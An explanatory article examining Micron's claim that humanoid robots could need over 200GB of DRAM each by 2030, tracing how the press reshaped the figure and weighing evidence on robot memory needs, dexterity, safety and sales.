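# Micron's projection that robots could need over 200GB of DRAM each by 2030

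## What Micron said about robots and memory

Micron Technology, based in Boise, Idaho, is one of the three large makers of DRAM, along with the South Korean companies Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix. DRAM is the fast working memory in phones, computers, cars and servers. On 30 September 2026, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors that highly automated cars typically carry more than 200 gigabytes (GB) of DRAM and that humanoid robots should need about as much. He said machines of this kind should become an important source of memory demand by the end of the decade. Within a day, the technology press had condensed his remarks into a prediction that robots could need 200GB or more each by 2030.

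According to Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), the average PC has about 16GB of DRAM, and nearly 80% of flagship smartphones now ship with 12GB or more. A robot with 200GB would have as much as a dozen average PCs, and more than the 128GB in the small workstations that Nvidia and AMD sell for running large language models at a desk.

Micron made the claim when memory was already scarce and expensive. According to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), Micron's quarterly revenue had reached $54.2 billion, almost five times the figure of a year earlier. Rising prices had pushed its gross margin to 87%, and the company expected supply to get even tighter in 2027 and 2028. A large new class of buyer would matter to everyone else who needs memory, and to Micron's shareholders, who were the audience for the remark.

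### Memory, storage and driving levels

DRAM holds the programs and data that a processor is using, and loses them when the power goes off. NAND flash is slower and cheaper but keeps its contents without power, so manufacturers use it for storage in phones and solid-state drives. A robot would keep its AI model in flash while switched off and copy it into DRAM to run it. Micron sells both, and calls DRAM "memory" and flash "storage". The 200GB in the September statement refers to DRAM, while a separate figure of several terabytes (a terabyte is 1,000GB) refers to flash.

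High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside an AI processor in a data center. Micron's current version, HBM4, holds 36GB in a twelve-chip stack, and the company has sent customers samples of a sixteen-chip stack with 48GB. LPDDR is low-power DRAM, the usual choice for phones, cars and robot computers, where the battery or cooling system limits power use. *Q&A with Micron’s VP and GM of Memory* (Cutress, 2026) describes LPDDR as finding a new role in data centers, while HBM is used with the newest AI processors. Micron favors LPDDR for servers because, by the company's own figures, it draws a third of the power of standard server modules.

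Memory makers call the amount of memory in one device its memory content. Demand from any market is the number of devices multiplied by the content of each, so robot demand can grow because people buy more robots or because each robot carries more memory. The confusion over "200GB by 2030" comes largely from failing to separate the number of robots from the memory in each.

"Physical AI" is the industry's name for AI that runs machines in the physical world, mainly driverless cars and robots. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape and is meant to do many tasks, whereas a factory arm does one. Hsiao (2026), in *Micron develops robot memory as Samsung, SK Hynix target physical AI*, reported in October that Micron was developing a memory architecture for humanoids. Samsung and SK Hynix, the other two large memory makers, were also working on products for machines that must process sensor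 data on limited battery power.

Micron compares robots to cars, so the levels of driving automation matter here. They run from L0, with no automation, to L5, a fully autonomous car, as PC Gamer explained when covering an earlier version of the claim. Tom's Hardware puts a car with a single automated system, such as cruise control, at L1, and a car that both steers and accelerates for the driver, such as a Tesla on Autopilot, at L2. L2+ is an informal label for more capable L2 systems, in which the driver is still always responsible. An L3 car drives itself in some conditions, but a person has to be ready to take over. An L4 car needs no driver as long as it stays within set conditions. According to TweakTown, this typically means staying within a geofenced area, a mapped zone that the car may not leave.

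### The statement of 30 September

Mehrotra made the remark on Micron's earnings call, the quarterly conference where executives present results to investors and take questions. 鲍, in *美光电话会*, published an AI-assisted Chinese translation of the prepared speech for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The short passage on physical AI moves from cars to robots and then to demand.

Mehrotra began with autonomous cars, which he described as the first major large-scale use of physical AI, and said Micron believed the trend would extend over time to humanoid robots and other autonomous systems. He said cars at L4 and above typically have more than 200GB of memory and several terabytes of storage, both more than ten times what today's L2+ and L3 cars carry, and that humanoid robots should have comparable needs. Because Micron expects both the number of machines and the content of each to rise,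 he said, physical AI could become an important driver of demand for memory and storage by the end of the decade. He added that several physical AI customers were already testing samples of Micron's next products. A short news item, 钛媒体's *美光科技CEO：除了数据中心，下一个巨大的增量市场将是物理AI*, follows the same sequence, from cars and the 200GB figure to robots and the end of the decade.

The 200GB figure is for cars. Mehrotra said, in the present tense, that L4 vehicles typically contain that much memory, and he applied the figure to humanoids by comparison. He gave no separate figure for robots and did not name a robot, processor or AI model that would use that much. The comparison could give a good estimate if the two machines do similar work with similar computers, but a reader who sees "200GB per robot" in a headline can't tell that the figure is based on an analogy.

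Micron expects physical AI to matter to the memory market by the end of the decade. That forecast depends on both the number of machines and the amount of memory in each, and it doesn't specify when a humanoid will first carry 200GB. Robots could reach that amount in 2028 or 2033, and either would be consistent with the forecast. The forecast could even come true with hardly any humanoids, because physical AI includes cars. If L4 taxis and private cars sold well enough, they could make the category important to Micron by 2030 while humanoids were still in pilot programs.

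Mehrotra also did not say how much demand would count as important. He gave no share of the market, number of robots or revenue figure. That makes the last step of the argument hard to disprove, because a company could reasonably call a market "important" at 5% of its sales or at 30%.

Micron's claim about what L4 cars contain today is factual, and a carmaker or a teardown could confirm or refute it now. Its sentences about humanoids and the end of the decade are expectations. Satya Kumar, Micron's head of investor relations, opened the call with a legal warning that such forward-looking statements carry risks and rest on current assumptions. In the English text of the March call, the same warning ends with the words "we assume no obligation to update these statements". Such warnings are standard for listed American companies and are no sign of bad faith, but they do mean that Micron has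 not committed itself to the 200GB figure.

### How the headlines changed it

TechRadar's *Fed up of AI eating all the RAM?* carried the version that spread. Its full headline has robots gobbling up "200GB+ of memory per unit come 2030". The more careful summary beneath it has robots putting more strain on supply towards the end of the decade, and says that "physical AI", not robots in particular, could need 200GB or more per unit. The headline combined the two statements and attached the date to the 200GB figure instead of the strain on supply, which turned a remark about L4 cars into a technical forecast for robots.

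TechSpot's *Micron says robots will keep RAM prices high* (2026) reported that Micron, in its guidance for the 2027 financial year, expected physical AI and humanoids to become bigger drivers of demand than AI data centers. It also reported that Micron believed robots could keep memory demand high through 2027 and beyond, even if the AI bubble burst.

Neither claim is in Micron's prepared remarks. Mehrotra called physical AI a potentially important driver and did not rank it above data centers. 钛媒体, reporting on the same call, described physical AI in its headline as the next huge market *besides* data centers, which is much closer to the remarks. It would also have been surprising for Micron to rank physical AI first. In the quarter it had just reported, its two data-center units took in about $34.3 billion, based on figures in 박 (2026), *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*. The unit that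 sells to carmakers and industrial customers took in $6.8 billion. Its sales would have to grow fivefold to match data-center sales even if those stayed flat, which Micron does not expect. Micron's September speech was mostly about data centers.

Mehrotra did not discuss a collapse in AI spending in the speech. He expected shortages in 2027 and 2028 because AI was raising demand faster than the industry could add factory space. TechSpot quotes Micron as citing "robust demand trends, including new upside requests from customers". Those are orders arriving now, and humanoids are not yet a market that could support memory prices in 2027. The closest support for TechSpot's claim is an older remark by Mehrotra, quoted in the same article, that humanoids will bring a "sustained, substantial multi-decade memory demand cycle". A memory maker might hope that such a long cycle would soften a slump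 in data-center orders, but Mehrotra's remark is not a forecast that it would.

Micron's statement may have changed partly because of how it reached these outlets. TechSpot linked its sentence on humanoids to an X post by Shay Boloor, an investor. TechRadar drew on a report by the technology site Wccftech and a post by Eric Jhonsa, a portfolio manager. Investors read earnings calls for statements that could move the share price, such as one about a new market for memory. The qualifications (that the figure applies to cars and the date to demand) are less useful to them.

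### From 300GB to 200GB

Micron had made the comparison before September. Over six months, the company gave investors and the press several versions of it, with slightly different numbers.

On the March call, Mehrotra said that the average car had less than L2 capability and about 16GB of DRAM, while vehicles with L4 autonomy "require over 300GB". He was less exact about robots. He said Micron believed it was on the cusp of a "20-year growth vector in robotics" and expected robots to become "one of the largest product categories in the technology world". A humanoid, he said, would have a computer that "rivals that of a high-end L4-capable automobile", and would therefore need "significant memory and storage capacity".

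In March, Micron called the memory robots would need "significant" but gave no figure, so the press inferred one from its comparison of robots with L4 cars. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm that follows memory prices, accurately described the comparison as "implying" around 300GB of DRAM for a robot. In its March article, TechSpot wrote that robots would require "a similar amount of capacity" to an L4 car, and PC Gamer wrote that both would need hundreds of gigabytes. The inference was fair, since a computer that rivals a car's will probably have a similar amount of memory.

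In June Micron switched to comparing robots with ordinary modern cars, saying that a humanoid would need ten times the memory and storage of an L2+ vehicle. Gasgoo's *A humanoid robot's storage needs match those of ten smart cars* reported this along with Micron's timeline, in which humanoids move from prototypes and small pilots to mass production in the second half of the decade. Here too, the date concerns how many robots there will be. Liang (2026), in *Behind Micron's bet for long memory demand cycles*, noted that investors took the remarks on robots and cars as a hint of where growth might come from after data centers.

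Converting the ratio to gigabytes requires knowing how much memory an L2+ car has. Micron had said in March that the average car has 16GB. If an L2+ car has somewhat more, a robot with ten times as much as an L2+ car would have somewhat over 160GB, which is well below 300GB and not far from 200GB.

In August, Mehrotra told CNBC that autonomous vehicles were the first major use of physical AI and that robots and AI-enabled consumer devices would add to demand later, TechSpot reported. In September, Micron projected that robots could need over 200GB of DRAM each by 2030.

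"Over 300GB" and "typically more than 200GB" do not contradict each other, since a car with 320GB satisfies both. But a company trying to impress investors with the size of a market does not usually cut its figure by a third if the larger one is still as easy to defend. In his prepared remarks, Mehrotra did not explain the lower number or mention that it had changed.

The two figures may differ because they describe different cars. In March Micron compared the humanoid's computer with that of a *high-end* L4 car. In September Mehrotra described what L4 cars typically carry, and a minimum for the whole class would naturally be lower than a figure for its best-equipped cars. Carmakers might also have found ways to use less memory as it became more expensive. Both explanations are guesses, but the September ratio gives some support to the first. If L4 cars have more than ten times the DRAM of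 L2+ and L3 cars, and an L4 car had only 200GB, then L2+ and L3 cars would have less than 20GB, barely more than the 16GB of an average car with simpler systems. The ratio is more plausible if the typical L4 car has well over 200GB, though Micron may not have meant it so exactly.

Micron's claim about robots became firmer as its number for cars fell. In March it compared the computers in robots and cars but described the robot's memory only as "significant". Journalists inferred the 300GB figure for robots that spring. By September Mehrotra was comparing memory and storage directly, and expected robots and cars to need about the same amount. The 200GB figure therefore follows from Micron's own words, provided that the humanoid's computer turns out to resemble the car's.

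## Micron's case that robots will be the next large buyers of memory

Micron expects a humanoid's computer to resemble a driverless car's because both machines have to perceive their surroundings and react within a fraction of a second. Such a computer has to keep its AI models on board, and the models are growing. Robot makers will therefore put more DRAM in each machine as the software improves, and sell more machines as the software makes them useful. These effects multiply, so ten times as many robots with twice the memory in each would need twenty times as much memory.

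At least one independent forecast partly supports Micron's case. The market research firm Counterpoint Research expects the DRAM that goes into humanoids to increase more than 20-fold between 2026 and 2030, while the average per robot doubles from 19GB to 39GB (Kwon, 2026, *로봇용 D램 수요 4년 새 20배…삼성·SK, 새 시장 공략*). That implies about ten times as many robots. Counterpoint, like Micron, expects both the number of robots and the memory in each to rise, but its 2030 average is less than a fifth of the 200GB that Micron says a robot could need.

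### Why the models have to be on board

A humanoid continuously adjusts its balance and grip using sensors for vision, touch, force and posture, which Gasgoo says number in the hundreds. If it sent those readings to a data center and waited for instructions, even a short delay could make it drop a cup or fall. A car has the same problem, since at 100 km/h it travels almost three meters in a tenth of a second.

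Vorhies, a marketing manager in the Micron unit that sells to carmakers and industrial customers, makes the same argument in *The rise of smarter robots and why memory is becoming their superpower* and adds two more reasons. A robot that runs its own models keeps working when the connection drops, and its owner keeps more control over the data, which matters when the robot films the inside of a home.

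The argument works best for fast control. A robot has to correct a stumble by itself, but it can wait a second or two for a remote computer to work out how to load a dishwasher. Vorhies accepts part of this division, leaving the cloud to coordinate fleets and learn from their combined experience. A maker who moves the slower planning to a data center needs less DRAM in the robot and more there. Micron would still sell memory, but the robot would have less than 200GB.

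### How much DRAM an L4 car has

Mehrotra did not tie the 200GB figure to a particular vehicle, such as a Waymo taxi, a car built on Nvidia's Drive computers or a Chinese robotaxi. His use of the present tense suggests he meant cars already on the road, but other details suggest he was giving a specification for future cars. In March he said that L4 cars "require" over 300GB, and Kwon, reporting on the September call in Korean, also wrote that they need 200GB or more. Mehrotra was also speaking of L4 "and above", and the only higher level is L5, which nobody sells.

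Micron is in a good position to know what carmakers are planning. By June, it had signed 16 multi-year supply agreements, nine of them with smaller customers in the car industry (Micron, 2026). The 200GB figure may well mix cars in service with designs that carmakers have shown to Micron. Micron calls the figure "typical", but neither it nor a carmaker has given an example, so we can't tell how many cars on the road have that much memory.

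A second difficulty is that Micron counts memory for the whole car. Its March figure was 16GB for an average car, and Micron expected demand to grow through "smart cabin" features as well as driver assistance. An L4 car also has nobody to take over when a computer fails, so it needs a backup that can at least bring it to a safe stop.

Micron's comparison was with a car's computer in March, but with the memory of the whole car in September. The total for a car will overstate what any one of its computers has. In an invented example, a car with 200GB might have 80GB in each of two driving computers and 40GB for the screens and everything else. Only one of those computers drives at any moment, so a humanoid with an equally good computer would need 80GB plus whatever its own work adds. A car with a small backup computer would have more of its memory in the main one.

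### What humanoids and driverless cars have in common

Robots and self-driving cars both use onboard neural networks to build a picture of their surroundings from cameras, predict how nearby people and objects will move, and plan a path. A company that has solved these problems for a car has a head start on a robot, and it would be natural to reuse the car's computer.

A humanoid does not need some of the features that use memory in a car. It walks at a few kilometers an hour, so it does not have to recognize a pedestrian 200 meters ahead, and it needs no passenger entertainment system. It may also need less backup, because stopping in a warehouse aisle is less dangerous than stopping in the fast lane. Balance is an exception, because a humanoid that shuts down in mid-step falls over, possibly onto someone.

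A robot adds hands, touch, balance and open-ended work. The first three make it very hard to control but produce little data. Five hundred touch and force sensors, each sending a four-byte reading a thousand times a second, generate 2MB per second, while a single uncompressed frame of high-definition video is about 6MB.

Sensor data would not fill 200GB, even with cameras included. *Micron Memory & Storage*, a guide to Micron's products for robots from the distributor Avnet, puts the output of a robot's cameras and other sensors at hundreds of megabytes per second. At 500MB per second, a robot would need almost seven minutes to fill 200GB, and it would normally copy anything worth keeping to flash long before then.

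The better reason to expect humanoids to need a large memory is that their work is open-ended. A driverless car has one job, on streets with lanes, signs and rules, while a humanoid in a kitchen or a warehouse may be asked to do something its designers never thought of, with objects it has not seen before. A model that can handle this may need much broader knowledge than one that drives. Gasgoo relies on this point to explain Micron's June claim, saying that humanoids will run large vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements, and will also map unfamiliar places and keep learning.

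But Gasgoo was explaining why a humanoid might need ten times as much memory as an L2+ car, whose software mainly keeps it in its lane, holds its distance and brakes. An L4 car also runs large models, so the same reasoning doesn't show that a humanoid would need as much memory as an L4 car. Some of the data Gasgoo describes, such as logs of past movements, would also belong in flash rather than DRAM. Gasgoo adds that a robot's joints constantly shake its chips, so it needs tougher, more expensive parts. That would affect how much Micron earns per gigabyte more than how many gigabytes each robot needs.

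The comparison with driverless cars makes it plausible that a humanoid needs far more memory than today's ordinary car. It is much weaker support for the 200GB figure, because that depends on how large the general-purpose models turn out to be, which can't be inferred from driverless cars.

### What robots carry now

Micron has published estimates of how much memory different kinds of robot contain. Vorhies lists typical amounts for current robots, and Avnet adds ranges for the next generation.

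| Type of robot | Typical DRAM now (Vorhies) | Next generation (Avnet) |
|---|---|---|
| Service robots, such as those that serve food or clean | 2–8GB | not given |
| Mobile robots that carry goods in warehouses | 4–64GB | 8–64GB |
| Factory arms | 8–64GB | 8–128GB |
| Humanoids | 16–128GB | 32–256GB |

By these figures, 200GB is well above what humanoids typically have today and toward the top of the range for the next generation. This is compatible with Mehrotra's September statement, which was about what humanoids will need. But his comparison suggests that a robot with 200GB would be ordinary, while these figures would make it one of the better-equipped machines of its generation. A maker now using 16GB would have to increase the memory in each robot more than twelvefold.

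Mehrotra's comparison has been more accurate for flash storage, where Vorhies already puts the typical humanoid at 1 to 4TB. Robot makers may have been more willing to match cars in storage because flash is much cheaper per gigabyte than DRAM.

Micron expects cars to come before humanoids, which affects how quickly the market could grow. Mehrotra did not say where humanoids would start, but factories and warehouses are more likely than homes. Factory and warehouse owners can rearrange the floor, keep people at a distance and work out what a robot saves in wages, none of which is easy in a home. Gasgoo lists logistics, home services and specialized inspection as emerging uses.

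The robots that factories and warehouses already buy are mostly arms and wheeled carriers, which need much less memory than humanoids. Vorhies cites a forecast by Mordor Intelligence, another market research firm, that the global robot market will reach $178 billion by 2030. That total covers every kind of robot, and a food-serving robot with 4GB adds little to Micron's sales. For robots to become a large market for Micron, humanoids have to sell well or simpler robots have to become much more like them.

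Avnet cites a smaller forecast for humanoids from Goldman Sachs, which expects that market to be worth $38 billion by 2035. That figure covers whole robots, including motors and batteries, and is less than the $54.2 billion that Micron took in during one quarter of 2026. If Goldman Sachs is right, memory for humanoids would be a small part of Micron's business in 2035.

That would count against the September claim that physical AI could be important by the end of this decade, unless cars account for most of the demand. It would not refute the "20-year growth vector" that Mehrotra described in March, because that period runs to 2046 and a market can be small for its first decade. Micron was more cautious on its June call. Mehrotra said that cars, industry and robotics, along with phones, PCs and new consumer devices, would increasingly "complement" growth led by data centers, and he set no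 date.

### Samples and contracts

In September, Mehrotra offered one piece of commercial evidence, saying that several physical AI customers were testing samples of Micron's next products. Memory makers send out samples early so customers can check that a chip works with their processor and survives heat and vibration. Customers then choose a supplier, finish their own products and place orders, and they can switch to a rival or cancel at any point.

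The samples therefore show that some customers are considering newer memory for their designs, but not how much memory each machine will have or how many machines there will be. The customers might not be robot makers, because Micron counts driverless cars as physical AI. The physical AI samples it described in March were automotive-grade LPDDR5.

Signed contracts are better evidence of demand, and so far they show more of it from the car industry than from robotics. Micron's strategic customer agreements commit a customer to take, or pay for, a set volume over several years. The 16 agreements signed by June cover roughly a fifth of Micron's DRAM volume over their term. Micron said the customers came from data centers, consumer electronics and the car industry, and it did not mention robotics. Agreements with car companies generally last three years, but the agreements typically run to the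 end of 2030, which covers most of the period in which Micron expects robots to become significant buyers of memory.

A robot maker could still be among these customers. Tesla, for example, builds both cars and the Optimus humanoid, and a company like it might sign as a carmaker and use some of the memory in robots. But a company planning to build hundreds of thousands of humanoids would have good reason to reserve memory during a shortage, and Micron announced no such deal, even though investors would have welcomed the news.

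Micron's sales do not yet show much demand from robots either. In the quarter it reported in March, revenue in the unit that sells to car and industrial customers rose 57% from the previous quarter, to a record $2.7 billion. Micron attributed the increase mainly to higher prices, and the unit shipped less memory than it had the quarter before. Shipments may have fallen only because memory is scarce and Micron sent its chips elsewhere, but the higher revenue is not a sign that robot makers are buying more.

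### New memory for robots

Micron is also designing memory for physical AI, a bigger commitment than sending out samples. In October Lee Cheol, a Micron vice-president, told a semiconductor fair in Seoul that the company was developing "edge inference memory", or EIM. Edge inference means running an AI model on the device itself. Eastmoney's *美光科技：正在为物理AI研发EIM存储器* (2026), citing the Korean trade publication The Elec, says EIM sits between the AI chip and the memory to cut delays and raise bandwidth, the number of gigabytes a processor can read each second. Micron has not disclosed the design. It is working on applying EIM to LPDDR6, the next generation of low-power DRAM, and people in the industry expect mass production in the second half of 2028.

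Cedar News' *Micron Developing EIM Memory for Humanoid Robots* (2026), which reposts the opening of The Elec's story, attributes the project to the limits of LPDDR. Humanoids rely on LPDDR to save battery power, but as their models grow, LPDDR alone is becoming too slow to supply the processor with data.

EIM is meant to make memory faster, and a robot that used it could have 64GB or 256GB, so the project is not evidence for or against the 200GB figure. It is good evidence that Micron takes robots seriously as a market. If production starts in late 2028, robot makers will have only about two years to design EIM into their machines and sell them in large numbers before the end of the decade.

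Micron is also developing a version that would sit directly on top of the processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron plans to use wafer bonding and High-NA EUV for next-gen DRAM*. The company presented it alongside a stacked form of HBM as part of its general DRAM plans. Robots are one possible use, but any device that runs AI models locally could benefit.

Samsung and SK Hynix are also preparing memory and storage products for robots, Hsiao reports. According to Kwon, Samsung said on its July earnings call that it was developing a set of robot chips, including low-power memory, image sensors and processors made in its contract factories. That month it also set up an office to develop and sell its own humanoids faster, which could make it one of the larger customers for its own robot memory. The office reports directly to the head of Samsung's consumer devices division.

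In June, SK Hynix announced a long-term agreement with Nvidia to develop new memory together, including for Jetson Thor, Nvidia's computer for robots. This is stronger evidence than a plan announced by a memory maker alone, because Nvidia decides how much memory its computers have and many robot makers buy them. But the agreement also covers Nvidia's Vera Rubin AI supercomputer, its Vera processor and its RTX Spark platform for PCs, so the two companies might well have signed it even if it hadn't covered robots. SK Hynix has also published a marketing article on its website about humanoids and the part AI memory may play in them.

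Press coverage has sometimes gone further than these plans. The Korea Daily's *humanoid memory market* (2026) describes the humanoid market as already driving new demand for Samsung and SK Hynix. Gasgoo was more careful in June, pointing out that humanoids were still expensive, their general-purpose software was immature and few were being sold. It described the memory makers' interest as positioning for later. This positioning costs them fairly little, because they can sell LPDDR that no robot maker buys for use in phones, cars or servers.

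## The case that robots will need less memory or arrive later

There are two reasons to doubt Micron's forecast: a useful robot may need far less than 200GB, and robots may not sell in large numbers by 2030. Counterpoint Research's forecast supports only the first. It implies about ten times as many humanoids in 2030 as in 2026, but with an average of 39GB each. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, the best-known proponent of the second, bases his case on robots' hands and legs rather than their memory.

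### Why 200GB may be too much

A robot may need only a compact onboard model for balance, grip and steering if a server, in the building or in a data center, handles the slower planning. Fifty warehouse robots with 200GB each would carry 10,000GB in total, much of it for planning that each robot does only occasionally. One shared server could do that planning with far less memory, which gives the owner a good reason to buy one while memory is this expensive.

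The argument is strongest for warehouses and factories, where the owner controls the network and knows the tasks in advance. It is weaker for homes, which have no server room and less predictable requests, but humanoids are likely to reach homes last.

### Dexterity and touch

Brooks's September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, makes the fullest argument that humanoids will arrive late. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba, and his group at MIT began building humanoids in 1992. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect that, within decades, humanoids will take over manual jobs and do them as well as people for less money. More modestly, he thinks the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, which puts it after 2035. Investors were still putting billions of dollars into humanoids when Fortune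 reported his view in February 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Brooks mainly criticizes the plan by Figure and Tesla, two American humanoid makers, to train their robots on video of people using their hands. The companies hope to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labeling and language models, which learned from huge amounts of data with few hand-written rules. Brooks replies that engineers in all those fields first put the data into a form that suited learning. Speech systems used decades of telephone research into which parts of a sound a listener needs. Image systems had a structure, inspired by studies of animal vision, that recognizes a cat wherever it appears in the picture. Language models process text that another program has already cut into words and word fragments. Nobody has done the equivalent for touch, and there is no established way to record, store and play back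 a touch.

Video does not record touch. To show why touch matters, Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anesthetized, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

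Some developers have a person operate the robot by remote control and train the model on the recordings, but this also captures very little touch data. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimates from videos that robots trained this way are precise to within 1 to 3 centimeters. That is good enough for folding towels but not for handling a match, which is about two millimeters thick.

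The match films don't settle whether robots need touch, because the woman had learned to use her hands with a sense of touch and then lost it. One of Brooks's readers commented that a machine that never had touch might learn to rely on other signals, such as those from infrared and ultrasonic sensors. Another recalled that skeptics once thought no machine could master language from text alone, because words refer to things the machine has never encountered. Brooks admits that the success of language models astonished him.

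In his reply to the first reader, Brooks said he was only arguing that ordinary cameras would not be enough. His argument doesn't rule out a humanoid with better sensors, and he describes a promising experiment at MIT. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed to it and moves the robot hand along with their own, while the system records what the robot's touch sensors detect. Brooks still expects such work to take years of research to produce solid laboratory demonstrations, and more years to lead to products.

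Even a humanlike sense of touch would add little to the case for 200GB. If a robot had 17,000 sensors in each hand, and each sensor sent four bytes a thousand times a second, its two hands would produce 136MB per second. That is less than Avnet's estimate for the cameras and other sensors that robots already have.

Some people who build humanoids share Brooks's doubts about the training. In *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an October article in MIT Technology Review, Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, says the idea that more training data will solve the problem is fundamentally flawed. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said in January that no humanoid company had any idea how to make its robots smart enough to be useful. According to *Media Monitor*, the most advanced systems can do complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at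 anything outside their training data. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* says robots still struggle with simple tasks such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables.

The best evidence against the doubters on this point is π0.7, a model from the startup Physical Intelligence. The company reported signs that π0.7 could combine skills it had learned separately to do something new. With no training for the task, a robot running the model almost got a sweet potato into an air fryer. Researchers would find this impressive because the robot worked out most of an unfamiliar job, but a customer would still have to finish the job.

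The comparison with GPT-2 also suggests that robots could improve quickly. OpenAI announced that model in February 2019, less than four years before ChatGPT. If robots improved at the same pace, they would become widely useful around 2030. But language models had the internet to learn from, and no collection of robot data comes close to that.

### Reliability and battery life

A robot that can do a task once may still be useless at work. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a demonstration video may show the one success in 100 attempts, and that the makers may have arranged the scene or edited the film to make the robot look faster and more reliable. Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, adds that usually either someone out of sight is controlling the robot remotely or the robot is repeating a programmed routine.

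Suppose a robot moves one item every 30 seconds, or 960 in an eight-hour shift. If it succeeds 99% of the time, it will fail about ten times a shift, and someone has to pick up what it dropped or free it when it gets stuck. At 99.9%, it will fail about once a shift, and one person could look after many robots. A video a few minutes long is too short to show which success rate a robot achieves, yet the difference may decide whether the robot saves any labor. Blake (2026) reports in *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026* that robot hands still fail regularly when they have to adapt to an object as they grasp it, which limits humanoids to repetitive work in controlled places.

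Blake also says that humanoids run for at most two to four hours on a charge, while industrial shifts last eight to twelve. If a robot works for three hours and then charges for one, the owner needs four robots to cover three posts. This makes humanoids more expensive but doesn't rule them out, and Black reports that Agility's newest robots charge faster and work longer between charges. Battery life is the obstacle least likely to hold humanoids back for a decade.

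### Safety near people

Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters away from a full-size walking robot. Today's humanoids balance by using powerful motors to correct every wobble. If one falls anyway, its legs can swing fast and hit whatever is in the way.

Large humanoids are more dangerous to stand beside than small ones, which seem safe. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, so a limb moving at the same speed has eight times the energy. Brooks does not expect humanoids to be certified for work areas shared with people until someone designs a much safer way of walking.

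A commenter on the essay who appears to work for Agility replied that robots can work in fenced-off areas in the meantime, as many factory robots already do. The commenter described a 24-month plan for a robot safe enough to work outside the fence in an industrial setting. If the 24 months began when the essay appeared, the robot would be ready in late 2027. Brooks answered that all future timelines are conservative "until they are not".

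Black reports that Agility's fifth-generation Digit will put down its load and squat when it meets a safety situation it doesn't understand, and that it has a tablet with an emergency stop button. Squatting is a sensible way to keep a robot from stopping in mid-step and falling over. But it requires power and a working control system, so the robot could still fall if either failed, whereas a wheeled robot that loses power usually just stops.

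Fences make the robots safer for now but weaken the case for buying humanoids. The main reason to give a robot a human shape is to let it work where people work without rebuilding the place. If the owner has to fence off an area anyway, a fixed arm or a wheeled machine may do the job for less.

Care homes would be harder still because robots there would have to touch people. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine humanoids making beds and handing coffee to elderly residents, but they set this hopeful scenario in 2036 and say it will remain fiction unless robots become safe.

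### Robots at work in 2026

The strongest commercial evidence that humanoids are coming sooner is Agility's order book, which the company disclosed when it listed on the stock market in November. According to Black, Agility has contracts worth $300 million to supply 1,000 fifth-generation Digits for three years, at $100,000 per robot per year. The customers include GXO Logistics, which runs warehouses, and AGCO, which makes farm equipment. Agility has also built a factory in Oregon that could make 10,000 robots a year, an ambitious number given that the United States has installed about 37,000 industrial robots a year over the last five years.

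The $100,000 fee is for one year, so over three years each robot would bring in $300,000, more than twice the $125,000 that Agility spent on materials for each robot of the previous generation. Black sees a mismatch between that materials cost and a single year's fee. Agility also has to pay for assembly, repairs and research, and it is still losing money, so it is unclear whether the contracts will be profitable.

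The customer's hourly cost depends on how much the robot works. Digit costs $50 an hour if it works one shift a day, or about 2,000 hours a year, and $25 if it works two. Time spent charging or waiting for someone to free a stuck robot raises the cost of each hour of actual work.

Agility plans to deliver the robots in the first half of 2027, so the contracts show that companies are willing to pay for humanoids but can't yet show how well the robots will do the work. Black expects Agility's quarterly reports to show the public how the robots compare with human workers and what goes wrong with them.

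China matters more for the number of robots, because Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026. Those shipments show that makers can already build and deliver humanoids, though not how many of the robots do useful work. Anyone who judges the industry by American companies alone could miss much of its progress. Chinese makers may find the American market harder to reach, since the Federal Communications Commission has added Chinese robots to its import ban list.

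The boldest predictions about humanoid robots have not held up well so far. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells computers for robots, said in January that humanoids would match human ability this year, according to *Media Monitor*. In late November, Black still found it hard to tell what they could really do. Elon Musk has predicted that Tesla's Optimus could cost as little as $20,000 and could go on sale to the public by the end of 2027. Blake estimates that an industrial humanoid costs $30,000 to $150,000 to make.

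Agility could succeed even if Brooks is right about hands. Black lists feeding materials into a machine and placing items in a tote, or bin, as work ready for automation, and neither task needs the dexterity to light a match. But a robot that does a few familiar warehouse tasks also has less need for the large general-purpose model that is the best reason to expect 200GB. The humanoids most likely to sell in large numbers by 2030 may therefore need the least memory.

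Brooks expects plenty of "humanoids" within fifteen years, but thinks many will have wheels, simple grippers and specialized jobs, and that people will still call them humanoids. If he is right, humanoid sales could match forecasts without creating the demand for memory that Micron expects.

### Micron's interest in the claim

Micron sells memory and is spending heavily on factories, so it gains if investors believe that demand will last. In March, Micron expected to invest more than $25 billion in the financial year that ended in early September. By the September call, 鲍 reports, it planned to invest about $25 billion in the first half of the next financial year alone and more in the second half, with most of the increase going toward new factories. These take years to build. A flash memory factory that Micron announced for Singapore should produce its first wafers in the second half of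 2028, and Micron will need customers for its output long after that.

Memory makers have overbuilt before, and investors will want to know who will buy all these chips in the 2030s. Micron can partly answer that, since by September it had signed 26 strategic customer agreements, some running to 2031, and customers had backed them with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. Robots are a natural candidate to provide demand after that. Gasgoo made a similar point in June, noting that robots gave Micron a future source of growth outside its existing markets when some people worried that demand for memory was overextended.

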